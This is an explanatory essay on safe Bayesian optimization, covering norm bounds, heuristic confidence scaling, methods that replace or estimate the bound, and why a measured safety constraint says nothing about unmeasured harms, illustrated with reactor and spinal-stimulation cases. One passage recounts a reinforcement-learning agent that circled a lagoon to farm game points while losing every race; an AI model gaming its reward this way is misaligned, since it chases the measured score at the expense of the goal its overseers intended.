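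Data can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. The smoothest function that fits the data gives a lower bound on the norm. For example, noise-free readings of 1 and −1 at two inputs with a kernel value of 0.9 rule out any B below 4.47. No finite set of readings gives an upper bound, because the function could still vary sharply between the tested inputs.

A user can choose a very large B to make the condition more likely to hold, but the algorithm then needs many more readings. In the reactor example, with a posterior mean of 1.2 and B = 2, the lower limit at a feed rate rises above zero after 4 readings there. With B = 10 it takes about 76 readings, and with B = 100 about 7,000. Until then, the algorithm can't certify any neighbouring feed rate from this one. Fiedler and colleagues add that users have no way to judge what counts as "very large". A B of 100 may be far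 too cautious for one kernel and machine but too small for another.

### What happens when the scaling factor is wrong

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew in 2024, every implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm had replaced the theorem's scaling factor with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They counted the original SafeOpt experiments among these, though they had to infer the exact settings from the description. A constant of 2 is too small whenever the norm is above 2, because the formula adds a noise term to B, the upper bound on the norm. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although the runs may still be safe.

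Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often the band fails with this heuristic. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 random inputs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The regression used the correct kernel, length scale and noise variance, so only the scaling factor, fixed at 2, was a guess. The band failed to contain the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

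The standard deviation is so large that the band must have failed very often for some functions and rarely for many others. If it had failed every time for about 27 functions and never for the other 73, the standard deviation would have been about 4,450, and the observed value is not far below that. The risk for a user with one machine depends mainly on which kind of function the machine has. The user doesn't know that, so the 27% average is not a useful estimate of their risk.

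A failure of the band does not always lead to an unsafe query, so the second test ran SafeOpt itself. The threshold was slightly below the function's average value, so some inputs were safe and others unsafe. The algorithm received a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope on a fine grid, information that no real user would have. With a scaling factor of 2, violations occurred in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function, which Fiedler and colleagues had selected because it produced many violations. They argue that this choice is fair because the guarantee has to hold for every function that meets the conditions. Across 100 functions, an average of 3.95% of runs had violations.

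They then replaced the heuristic with a valid scaling factor that a computer can evaluate during the run:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

K is the kernel matrix of the inputs tried so far, so the formula uses the information the run has gained instead of γ, the largest possible amount. It still requires B. With B set to the true norm and δ = 0.01, none of the 10,000 runs on the selected function had a violation. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 did.

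The results over all 100 functions also show how much exploration each choice of B allowed. Final performance is how far the recommended input's value is above the threshold, as a percentage of how far the best possible value is above it. The last row is for LoSBO, an algorithm that does not use B for safety.

| Scaling factor or algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Final performance |
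|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The theorem limits the violation rate for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the rate on the worst function was more than thirteen times δ = 1%, but the average across functions was below δ, so a test that averaged over many functions could have missed the problem. The correct B avoided all violations, but 30% of runs never started exploring. Doubling the correct B raised this share to 68%, even though the problem had only one input dimension and a known kernel. A user who doesn't know the norm to within a factor of two may therefore get a search that is unsafe or one that never starts.

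A wrong length scale can have the same effect as a wrong B. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues used Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel. They gave the algorithm the true norm but made its length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and, for the worst function, in 943 of 10,000. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but either would be far above the 1% the user had asked for.

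These tests used random functions, so they do not show how often heuristics fail on real machines. Researchers have reported success in many applications with a constant scaling factor. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, in practice, SafeOpt-type algorithms search cautiously but do not enforce a hard safety constraint.

### Certifying with a slope and a noise limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising experiments but no longer uses it to decide which ones are safe. The user supplies L and a hard limit E on the noise, so that no reading is ever off by more than E. A candidate x enters the safe set if some earlier query xₛ, with reading yₛ, satisfies

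yₛ − E − L · d(xₛ, x) ≥ h.

The safety proof takes one line. If ηₛ is the noise in the reading, then

g(x) ≥ g(xₛ) − L · d(xₛ, x) = yₛ − ηₛ − L · d(xₛ, x) ≥ yₛ − E − L · d(xₛ, x) ≥ h.

The first step follows from the Lipschitz condition, the second from the definition of the reading, the third from the noise limit, and the last from the admission rule. Every admitted candidate is therefore safe, and the seed is safe by assumption. This guarantee has no failure probability. A wrong kernel, length scale or B can slow the search but can't cause a violation.

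In the reactor example, suppose a reading is 1.2, the thermometer is never off by more than 3 degrees (E = 0.3), and L = 2. That single reading then certifies all feed rates within 0.45 of the one tested. The theorem's band with B = 2 certified a similar distance, 0.48, but needed the equivalent of ninety-nine readings.

This efficiency comes from the hard noise limit, which normally distributed noise doesn't satisfy. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading exceeds the true value by more than 0.3 with probability 0.00135. The chance of at least one such error in a hundred readings is about 13%. LoSBO does not average readings, so one such error can cause it to certify an unsafe feed rate, and later readings don't reverse the certification.

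In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit. The proof doesn't require this, but it prevents false alarms. If E equals the true limit, LoSBO can get a reading below the threshold at a safe setting, and an operator might then make an emergency stop. Doubling E ensures that the readings at newly certified settings, and not only the true values, stay above the threshold.

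LoSBO loses the exploration guarantee because the original proof relies on the model and the safe set working together, and LoSBO separates them. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore some functions properly, although they found no such functions in their tests. They also built a variant that doesn't need a finite list of candidates and tested it with up to ten input dimensions.

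LoSBO replaces B with two numbers, L and the noise limit, that someone may be able to justify for a particular machine. An engineer can often argue for a value of L from heat capacities or flow rates, and other engineers can check the argument. No comparable argument is available for B, so nobody can justify a value for it. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown as well, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. They are right about estimation from data, but the engineer's argument doesn't depend on it.

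The two kinds of knowledge are also unequal in strength. A function with norm at most B satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ B · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)),

so B already limits how fast the function can change, and Tokmak and colleagues use this inequality in place of L. The reverse does not hold, since a function with a small slope can have a huge norm, as the ripple did.

### Estimating the norm from data

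Another group of methods keeps B but estimates it during the run. Since the data only give a lower bound, each method has to assume something about the parts of the function it has not observed.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that agree with the readings so far. Each is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, so its norm is easy to compute. A neural network proposes a value for the norm bound B, and the algorithm checks whether B exceeds the average norm of the random functions by a statistical margin. If it doesn't, the algorithm generates more random functions and, if necessary, multiplies B by a safety factor. For a function with a true norm of 1, the check required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

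The statistical margin covers only the difference between the average norm of a finite number of random functions and the average norm of infinitely many. The method assumes that the real function's norm is no larger than this infinite average. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate this assumption, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few samples. The average also depends on how large the user allows the random bumps to be. In one comparison, their choice of bump size produced norms of up to about 10, so a guess about bump size had partly replaced the guess about B. They prove a bound on the norm under this assumption but leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

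The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gives such a proof under a different assumption, that the norms of the real function and the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The algorithm can then sort the random norms and choose one near the top, which is roughly the 80th largest of 1,000 with the paper's settings. If the assumption holds, the real norm is unlikely to be larger than the chosen one.

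The norm estimate was too low for 2 of 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. In another test, on a function of norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries with the norm bound B = 1, and with B = 25 it did not find the optimum in the available rounds. The new algorithm found the optimum without any unsafe queries. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds using only safe experiments.

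The resulting guarantee has two levels. With the paper's settings, we can be at least 99% confident, over the random functions, that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. A user can ask for stricter values, but the guarantee still rests on the same assumption. Tokmak and colleagues accept that this assumption implies the software can sample from the distribution that produced the unknown function, which is not true of a real reactor. They describe the result as essentially Bayesian. Like the guarantee of Amani and colleagues, it concerns a population of functions, not one particular machine.

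Wenzel and colleagues give a more rigorous method for functions that a user can safely evaluate anywhere without noise. They interpolate the function on finer and finer grids and record the norm of each interpolant, which rises towards the true norm. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel's space requires, the remaining gap in the squared norm shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. Suppose the squared norms are 3, 3.5 and 3.75 at spacings of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The gap appears to halve each time, so the estimated limit is 4 and the estimated norm is 2. A second algorithm uses the observed rate to estimate an upper bound on the norm.

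This approach covers kernels such as the Matérn family, but Wenzel and colleagues exclude the squared exponential kernel because the necessary theory does not yet exist. The estimate also assumes that the grids are fine enough for the final rate of convergence to be visible. The main restriction for safe optimization is that the method needs to evaluate the function freely. An engineer who could safely measure every feed rate, including those that overheat the reactor, would not need a safe search. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as a control law that is slow to compute and that an engineer wants to approximate. An engineer could apply it to a simulation of the reactor, but would then have to show that the real reactor's norm is no larger than the simulated one.

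### Relaxing the noise condition or the safety requirement

The December 2025 work by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann replaces the sub-Gaussian noise condition with a requirement that the user can draw samples from the noise distribution, which may have heavy tails. It keeps the other conditions. In each round, the algorithm draws samples and uses the largest absolute value as that round's noise limit. With one function and a target of 1% for both levels of the guarantee, the first round needs 508 samples and the hundredth needs 1,425.

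The scaling factor depends on the square root of the sum of these limits' squares, so the band can widen considerably. If the limit is 0.3 in each of a hundred rounds and the regression uses a noise variance of 1, the noise can add as much as 3 to the scaling factor. In the reactor example, the noise term was 0.46. The guarantee for the band is also weaker than the original because it limits the failure probability in each round, with high confidence over the drawn samples, whereas the original δ covers all rounds together. B must still be known, and the samples must come from the same distribution as the real noise at the settings that the algorithm tries.

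Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the function by allowing some violations. In its online form, the algorithm adjusts its level of caution based on whether its past queries were safe. Suppose it starts with a scaling factor of 2 and allows a violation rate of 5%. It adds 0.95 to the factor after each violation and subtracts 0.05 after each safe query. Whenever the factor exceeds 4, the algorithm returns to the seed, which is safe.

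The limit on the scaling factor also limits the number of violations. After T rounds with V violations, the factor has changed by V − 0.05T. It can never exceed 4.95, since a violation can occur only while it is at most 4. Therefore V − 0.05T ≤ 2.95, and in 50 rounds there can be at most 5 violations. This bound holds for every function, however rough, and does not depend on the kernel, B or L. It requires a safe seed and readings accurate enough to show whether a violation occurred.

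The limit applies to the number of violations over the run, so any particular query may be unsafe. Even with the allowed rate set to zero, when the algorithm adds 1 after each violation and never subtracts anything, it could make three unsafe queries before retreating to the seed, because it learns that it needs more caution only by violating the constraint. That risk may be acceptable if a violation spoils a batch or causes a patient a minute of discomfort, but not if the first violation bursts the reactor.

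All of these repairs concern the function that the sensors measure. For the reactor, LoSBO's L limits how fast the temperature can change, and E limits the thermometer's error. The norm estimates describe the roughness of the temperature margin, the noise samples are thermometer errors, and the conformal method counts runs that became too hot. An engineer who proved all these assumptions would have a strong case that the reactor stays below its temperature limit, but no evidence about a toxic by-product that nobody measures.

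## Why does the theorem say nothing about what is not measured?

Suppose the reactor meets every condition of the theorem, so that with probability at least 1 − δ no experiment in the run exceeds the temperature limit. The theorem still puts no limit on the toxic by-product that nobody measures.

Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the constraints "define the safety of the underlying system". If temperature is the only constraint, a feed rate that keeps the reactor cool but contaminates the product therefore counts as safe. The theorem's conditions also do not imply any probability that such a cautious search will avoid most other harms, as the following derivation shows.

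### Two reactors that produce the same data

Let u(x) be the by-product margin at feed rate x, as a fraction of the harmful concentration. A value of 0.3 means the concentration is 30% below the harmful level, and −1 means it is twice that level. Harm occurs when u(x) is below zero. The seed is a feed rate of 3.

Suppose two reactors have the same yield f, temperature margin g and measurement noise. In reactor A, u is 0.3 at every feed rate. In reactor B, u is 0.3 at the seed and −1 at every other feed rate.

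1. The algorithm chooses each feed rate from its past data and its own random numbers: xₜ = π(x₁, y₁, z₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, ξ). Here y stands for yield readings, z for temperature readings, and ξ for any random numbers the algorithm uses, for example to break ties. The list contains no reading of u.
2. Give both reactors the same noise and the same random numbers. The first query is the same in both, because there are no data yet. If all queries so far agree, the readings agree too, and so does the next query. The two runs are therefore identical from beginning to end.
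3. Since this is true for every draw of the noise and the random numbers, any sequence of queries is equally likely in both reactors. Let p be the probability that a run tries at least one feed rate outside the seed.
4. The probability of harm from the by-product is 0 in reactor A and p in reactor B.
5. Both reactors satisfy all the theorem's conditions, because none of them mentions u. Any bound on this harm that followed from the conditions would have to hold for both reactors, so it could not be lower than p.

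For a search that works well, p is usually close to 1, because the algorithm normally has to try new settings to find a better one, even though it can sometimes certify a new setting from readings at the seed alone. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, about 70% of runs with the correct B started exploring, and none had a violation. If an unmeasured effect had been harmful everywhere outside the seed, about 70% of these runs would have caused harm, assuming every run that explored tried a setting outside its seed. For LoSBO, which explored in nearly every run, the figure would have been above 99.9%.

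The derivation doesn't use any property of SafeOpt, so it also applies to LoSBO, to random search and to an engineer who chooses feed rates by hand from the same readings. It requires that u does not influence the choices. If an operator smells something strange and stops the run, the operator is crudely measuring the by-product, and the two runs can differ.

Reactor B's by-product jumps from a harmless level to twice the limit as soon as the feed rate changes, which may look contrived. A chemist might be able to exclude reactor B by ruling out such a jump, or by knowing that the by-product forms only at high temperatures. Either fact would be an assumption about the by-product that the engineer has to add to the theorem's conditions and justify separately.

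Suppose an engineer thinks before the run that her reactor has a 5% chance of being reactor B. Any set of readings is as likely from one reactor as from the other, so by Bayes' rule the probability is still 5% after the run, however many readings she takes. If the run is almost certain to leave the seed, the chance of harm is about 5%, even if δ is 1%.

### Published results with the same structure

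The closest published version concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward from the reward the agent observes. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reports the maximum reward. For every environment with true rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a mirror environment in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. They also change how the sensor distorts the reward, so that the agent observes the same rewards as before.

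The agent behaves the same way in both environments because its observations have the same distribution. Over 100 steps, an agent that earns 70 units of true reward in one environment therefore earns 30 in the other. If the best possible total is 100 in each, it falls 70 short in the other environment. The smallest worst-case shortfall any agent can achieve is 50, by earning 50 in both. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that any agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half of the largest possible one, if every true reward function and every distortion is possible.

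Their proof depends on a distorted reward signal, but the reactor argument works even if every instrument is accurate, because the harm comes from a quantity that no instrument measures.

Partial monitoring is the study of repeated decisions in which the learner does not directly see its losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter that labels each message as spam or not spam and never finds out whether it was right. The filter's choices have the same distribution whether all n messages are spam or none are. Every label that is wrong in one case is right in the other, so the expected mistakes in the two cases add up to n, and in at least one case the filter makes at least n/2 mistakes in expectation. Always giving the right label would have produced none. Lattimore and Szepesvári call such games hopeless, even though the learner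 knows in advance exactly how losses and feedback depend on its action and the hidden outcome.

In another version of the game, the filter can also answer "don't know", which incurs a fixed penalty and reveals what the message was. If this penalty is more than half the penalty for a mistake, the expected excess loss grows like n^(2/3). If it is less than half, the expected excess loss grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors. Learning becomes possible because one action gives feedback that depends on the hidden outcome. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives a similar classification for linear losses. There too, the excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless the observations let the learner estimate the difference in loss between any two actions.

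These results concern total loss. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) includes a result about a constraint that must hold in every round. The learner knows some safe actions and a family of functions that contains the true constraint. Suppose it has learned the constraint's exact values on the safe actions, but for every other action, some function in the family fits those values and makes that action unsafe. To guarantee safety, the learner must then choose only from the known safe actions. If the best safe action outside this set is better than every action in it by some amount, the learner loses at least that amount in every round.

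Sridharan and Yoo show that this can happen even when the learner measures the constraint. In their example, each action is a vector a, and it is safe if the product of a with an unknown vector is not positive. The only action known to be safe is a = 0, for which the product is always zero. Repeating it reveals nothing about the unknown vector, so the safe set never grows.

At best, the engineer knows the by-product function u only at the seed, so she cannot rule out reactor B at any other feed rate. She can guarantee that the by-product stays below its limit only by keeping the feed rate at 3. If the best harmless feed rate would yield 2 kg more per batch, she gives up 200 kg over a hundred batches. To do better, she needs some assumption about u. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration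 without prior knowledge of the safety feature "an impossible task". Similarly, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) concludes that, without further assumptions, an agent that cannot try catastrophic actions can only guess which ones they are.

### Conditions that would extend the guarantee

One possible condition limits how fast the by-product margin can change. Suppose u is at least m at the seed and has Lipschitz constant Lᵤ. Then

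u(x) ≥ m − Lᵤ · d(x, seed),

so every feed rate within m/Lᵤ of the seed is harmless. With m = 0.3 and Lᵤ = 1.5, this distance is 0.2. In the earlier reactor example with B = 2, the algorithm certified feed rates up to 0.48 away. At a feed rate of 3.4, the temperature margin is at least 0.95 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.15, or 1.5 degrees, so the algorithm can certify it. The by-product margin there could be as low as 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.4 = −0.3, which is 30% above the limit.

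The difference grows during the run. The algorithm can use temperature readings at 3.4 to certify feed rates even further from the seed. It takes no readings of the by-product, so the harmless distance stays at 0.2. An engineer who trusts the two numbers can remove candidates outside the range from 2.8 to 3.2 before the run. Every query then satisfies u(x) ≥ 0, whether or not the confidence band for temperature holds. To justify the numbers, she could send samples of the normal product to a laboratory to find m, and derive Lᵤ from the chemistry of the side reaction. If Lᵤ is really 3, the harmless distance is only 0.1.

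A different condition links the by-product to the temperature. Suppose that, at every candidate feed rate,

u(x) ≥ a · g(x) − η, with a > 0.

The temperature margin then stands in for the by-product, and keeping g above η/a keeps u above zero. For example, if a = 0.25 and η = 0.1, a threshold of h = 0 guarantees only that u is at least −0.1, so the by-product could still exceed its limit by 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.4, a margin of 4 degrees, ensures that u is at least zero. The guarantee then covers the by-product as well, with the same failure probability δ, but the certified radius falls from 0.48 to 0.28.

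The engineer can't test this link with temperature readings alone, because reactors A and B produce the same readings but the link holds only in A. Paired measurements of temperature and by-product at the seed are not enough either, because the two reactors agree there. The engineer needs paired measurements at other feed rates, or a chemical argument that covers those rates. A general correlation is insufficient, because even one feed rate at which the link fails can cause harm.

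Doubt about the link also raises the bound on the probability of harm. If the engineer is 90% confident that the link holds, her bound on the total probability of harm is about 0.1 + δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers that bound only from 11% to 10.1%.

Everitt and colleagues consider a similar assumption for reinforcement learning, that the true reward never differs from the observed one by more than a fixed amount. They reject it because it fails in all their examples, where the observed reward can be high while the true reward is zero or very small. Their positive results instead assume that the observed reward is correct in some known safe states and wrong in at most a limited number of others.

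Earlier data can also provide the missing connection. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, study constraints that contain a quantity the algorithm never observes during the run. In their medical example, a new blood pressure treatment must not be much worse than standard care, but the algorithm can't observe how a patient who receives the new treatment would have responded to standard care.

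Their method uses data from patients who received standard care. It trains a model on part of the data to predict the outcome, then measures how far real outcomes in the rest exceed the predictions. Adding a high quantile of these errors to a new patient's prediction gives an upper limit that holds for the unobserved outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee requires the earlier patients and the new one to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. If the new patients are older, for instance, the method restores exchangeability by giving more weight to older patients in the earlier data, provided the weights are correct.

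The guarantee allows some rate of violations, and the unobserved quantity uses up part of it. If α is the allowed rate and ε is the part used up, the algorithm has to aim for a rate of (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 1%, that target is about 4%, and with four estimated quantities it falls to about 1%. In tests on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, the violation rate stayed below the limit. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become too cautious and keep returning to standard care, and that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications.

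This does not contradict the two-reactor argument, because the earlier data contain measurements of the missing quantity. Avery and colleagues note that their approach extends to any constraint with an estimated quantity, so the engineer could try it on the by-product. But standard care has a long record, while nobody has measured the by-product at new feed rates. When the population changes, the method weights each case by how common it is in the new setting relative to the earlier data. A feed rate of 3.4 that never occurs in the earlier data would have an infinite weight, so the upper limit on the by-product would also be infinite, and the method would correctly not certify that feed rate. To get a useful limit, someone has to measure the by-product at similar feed rates first, perhaps in a small pilot reactor that contains the product.

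### What a safety function can leave out

The by-product is another variable in the same experiment. It has a definite value at each feed rate and appears at the same time as the temperature. If the engineer installs a suitable sensor, she can add the by-product as a second safety function, and the theorem then covers it under the same conditions as temperature.

Cumulative and delayed effects are harder to include. Suppose each experiment corrodes the reactor wall by about 0.02 mm, and the wall becomes dangerously thin after losing 2 mm. A feed rate that is harmless in round 5 can burst the wall in round 100. No function of the feed rate alone can describe this, because the danger depends on all the earlier experiments. A thickness sensor would help, but the safety function would also need the wall's current state as an input. Other effects, such as an illness that takes years to develop,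 appear only after the run has ended, so they can't influence any of its queries.

Turchetta and colleagues address part of this problem for a robot that moves through an unknown area. A location can satisfy the safety threshold and still have no safe way out, so their algorithm sends the robot to a location only if it can return through other certified locations. This check requires a known model of where each action leads, and SafeOpt has no such model.

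Effects on other people and places may depend on more than one experimenter's choices. If ten plants discharge the by-product into the same river, and each releases a fifth of what the river can safely carry, the total is twice the safe amount, although no plant exceeds that amount alone. A sensor at one plant's outlet would not detect the problem, and each plant's engineer can complete a run without a violation.

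The theorem's conditions fail if the temperature margin itself drifts, that is, changes over time. For example, if the margin at some feed rate starts at 0.15 and falls by 0.01 per week, it reaches zero after 15 weeks, but the feed rate stays in the safe set. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes a static environment. In their spinal stimulation trials, this meant assuming that the patient's condition and response did not improve over time, although the trials lasted ten weeks and were part of a rehabilitation programme.

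An unmeasured quantity can also drift without violating any of the theorem's conditions. As the catalyst ages, the reactor might produce more by-product at the same temperature. The guarantee for temperature would still hold, but the by-product margin the engineer measured at the seed last year would be out of date.

### Why a smaller failure probability or more data does not help

The failure probability δ bounds the chance that the confidence band for the measured functions is wrong. In the reactor example, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the certified radius only from 0.48 to about 0.47, where the by-product margin could still be as low as −0.41. A small enough δ would make the band so wide that the algorithm could not certify anything outside the seed. This would prevent harm in reactor B, but only by stopping the search.

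More temperature data can increase the risk. If the true temperature margin at the seed is 1.2, the lower limit would approach 1.2 with unlimited readings there, and the certified radius would grow from 0.48 to 0.6. The algorithm could then move further from the feed rate where the by-product level is known. A more accurate thermometer has the same effect.

Methods that adjust to past violations have no advantage when a quantity isn't measured. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that the algorithm can count violations if it observes the constraint without noise. With noisy readings, the algorithm can guarantee the limit on violations only with a certain probability. The by-product has no readings, so the algorithm would never register a violation or become more cautious.

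### When a higher yield means more harm

In the two-reactor argument, the harm comes from leaving the seed, regardless of which way the search goes. Maximizing the objective f can make things worse if settings with higher yields also tend to produce more by-product. Suppose the yield rises steadily with the feed rate, and the by-product margin is 0.3 at a feed rate of 3 and falls by 1.5 per unit. The algorithm can certify feed rates between 2.52 and 3.48 in the example. The yield is highest at 3.48, where the by-product is 42% above its limit. A feed rate chosen at random from the certified range would have kept the by-product within its limit about 71% of the time.

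A constraint on one harm can also push the search towards another. Suppose the engineer can raise the yield by heating the reactor more or by adding more of one reagent.

| Setting | Yield | Temperature margin g | By-product margin u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| More heat | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| More reagent | 78% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Without a safety constraint, the optimizer would choose more heat, which exceeds the temperature limit by 5 degrees but keeps the by-product within its limit. A SafeOpt-type algorithm that can reach the third setting would recommend more reagent, which keeps the temperature 6 degrees below its limit but puts the by-product 40% over its own. The temperature constraint is still worth having, since overheating could burst the reactor. But it changes which settings the algorithm recommends, so the engineer can't assume that the unmeasured effects stay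 the same.

Everitt and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an agent trained on a boat racing game found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score this way while losing every race. The score did not measure progress along the track, so the agent had no incentive to leave the lagoon.

A higher yield can come with more harm or less. If the by-product forms from material that would otherwise become product, settings with a higher yield may produce less of it, and the search for yield would reduce the harm. The engineer cannot tell which case applies from yield and temperature readings alone, but can find out by measuring yield and by-product together at several feed rates.

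## What did the safety function cover in real uses?

Researchers have used safe Bayesian optimization on patients with spinal injuries, on drones and on particle accelerators. In each case, someone had to choose the safety function, and that choice determined which hazards the algorithm could take into account.

### StageOpt and a patient's grip

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on a patient with paralysis in all four limbs, using a 32-channel electrode to stimulate the spinal cord. They wanted to find patterns of active channels that helped the hand grip. They ran 564 trials over 10 weeks, each with one fixed pattern.

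The team used a variant of StageOpt that learns the objective from comparisons. After each trial, the algorithm receives only a yes-or-no answer to whether the current pattern was better than the previous one. It assumes that the probability of a "yes" depends on the two patterns' true values, for example through

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(x₂) − f(x₁))).

If x₁ is better by 1 unit, a person chooses it about 73% of the time. This suits quantities that people find easier to compare than to score.

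Comparisons can't replace a safety measurement. If two patterns both hurt, the one that hurts less ranks higher, even though both may be below the safety threshold. The variant therefore still requires a numerical measurement of every safety function, and Sui and colleagues explain that this preserves the safety guarantee.

The paper does not report what the safety function measured in the clinical test. Elsewhere, it suggests asking patients about comfort and names two hazards of bad stimulation, pain and negative effects on rehabilitation. If the team scored comfort, the constraint covered pain but not a stimulation pattern that felt comfortable and slowed the patient's recovery.

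The paper also doesn't report who set the threshold, which scaling factor and norm bound the team used, or whether the algorithm certified patterns with a Lipschitz constant L or from the confidence band alone, which Sui and colleagues recommend when L is hard to estimate. Without these details, readers can't check whether the theorem's conditions held in the patient test.

The paper reports that StageOpt selected no unsafe patterns in 564 trials. That is a good result, but that many trials alone cannot establish a very low rate of violations. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, but this was a clinical judgment and did not follow from the exploration theorem.

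After about 400 trials, the patterns also scored better than the physician's best choice. If the trials were evenly spread, this happened around the seventh week. The paper compares the scores with a constant value for the physician's choice, but a patient whose grip was recovering might have scored higher in the seventh week with any pattern, including the physician's. The algorithm's model assumes no recovery, so it cannot separate the effect of a better pattern from the effect of recovery.

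### Who controlled the current

StageOpt chose only the electrode pattern. For each pattern, the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of stimulation frequencies and amplitudes to find the best combination for gripping.

The safety function had to summarize several stimulations at different currents in one number. Suppose comfort is scored from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, and a pattern scores 8 at a low current, 6 at a medium current and 3 at a high one. The pattern passes if the team uses the average score, 5.7, but fails if the team uses the lowest. If the team uses only the score at the current that gives the best grip, the pattern passes if that current is low or medium and fails if it is high.

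The algorithm's certification would cover every current in the range only if the summary were the lowest score. Sui and colleagues do not report which summary they used. The narrow range was also a safety measure, because it limited the dose regardless of what the algorithm had learned. The people running the trial chose the range, and the theorem does not help justify it.

The paper reports no harm outside the constraint, but it also describes no separate check for such harm, such as a follow-up after the ten weeks or a comparison of the patient's recovery with that of similar patients. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

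### A clinical test with a much weaker guarantee

In a later test, the safety scores came from the people in the room. Wei, Yi and colleagues, including Sui, reported it in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), which introduced HdSafeBO, a method for problems with dozens to thousands of settings. When they tried SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 1,000 input dimensions, it never got beyond its initial points.

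HdSafeBO explores faster because it admits a setting if the upper limit of the confidence band is above the threshold, while the usual safety rule requires the lower limit to be above it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the model predicts a safety value of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With a scaling factor of 2, the upper limit is 0.2, so HdSafeBO admits the setting. Under the model, the probability that this setting is safe is about 5%.

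Wei and colleagues prove that each trial is safe with probability at least α if the scaling factor satisfies

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They used β = 2 in all their experiments. Since Φ(2) is about 0.977, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 2.3% that any given trial is safe. A guarantee of 95% would need β = −1.64, which turns the upper limit into a lower one. They acknowledge that the optimistic rule is suitable only when the required probability is below one half.

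Unlike the SafeOpt theorem, this guarantee applies to each trial separately and assumes that the safety function is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

The patient in this test was paraplegic, with paralysis of the legs, and had an implanted array of 16 contacts. Unlike StageOpt, HdSafeBO chose the current as well as the contacts. During each trial, the patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair and received stimulation for 800 milliseconds at 10 pulses per second. The team recorded the electrical activity of eight leg muscles and calculated how selectively the stimulation had activated the target muscle:

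selectivity = target activity / (1 + total activity of the other muscles).

The objective was selectivity, which is 0.4 if the target muscle's activity is 0.6 and the other muscles' activities add up to 0.5. For safety, the team asked the patient and the therapists for a score after each stimulation. The therapists supervised every trial, and the hospital's review board had approved the study.

The team began with 132 trials of configurations that were already common in therapy. They then ran another 504 trials over one month. HdSafeBO chose the configurations for 441 of these, and the therapists chose the other 63. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight muscles. The patient and therapists rated three of HdSafeBO's choices unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or physical damage.

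Three unsafe choices out of 441 is a rate of 0.7%. The guarantee was consistent with far more unsafe choices, since a 2.3% chance of safety per trial corresponds to about 10 safe trials out of 441, so something else must explain why 438 were safe. Wei and colleagues had limited the search to configurations consistent with clinical practice, and they warn that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. The initial trials and the method's tendency to search near its best safe result probably helped too.

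### What a human rating can register

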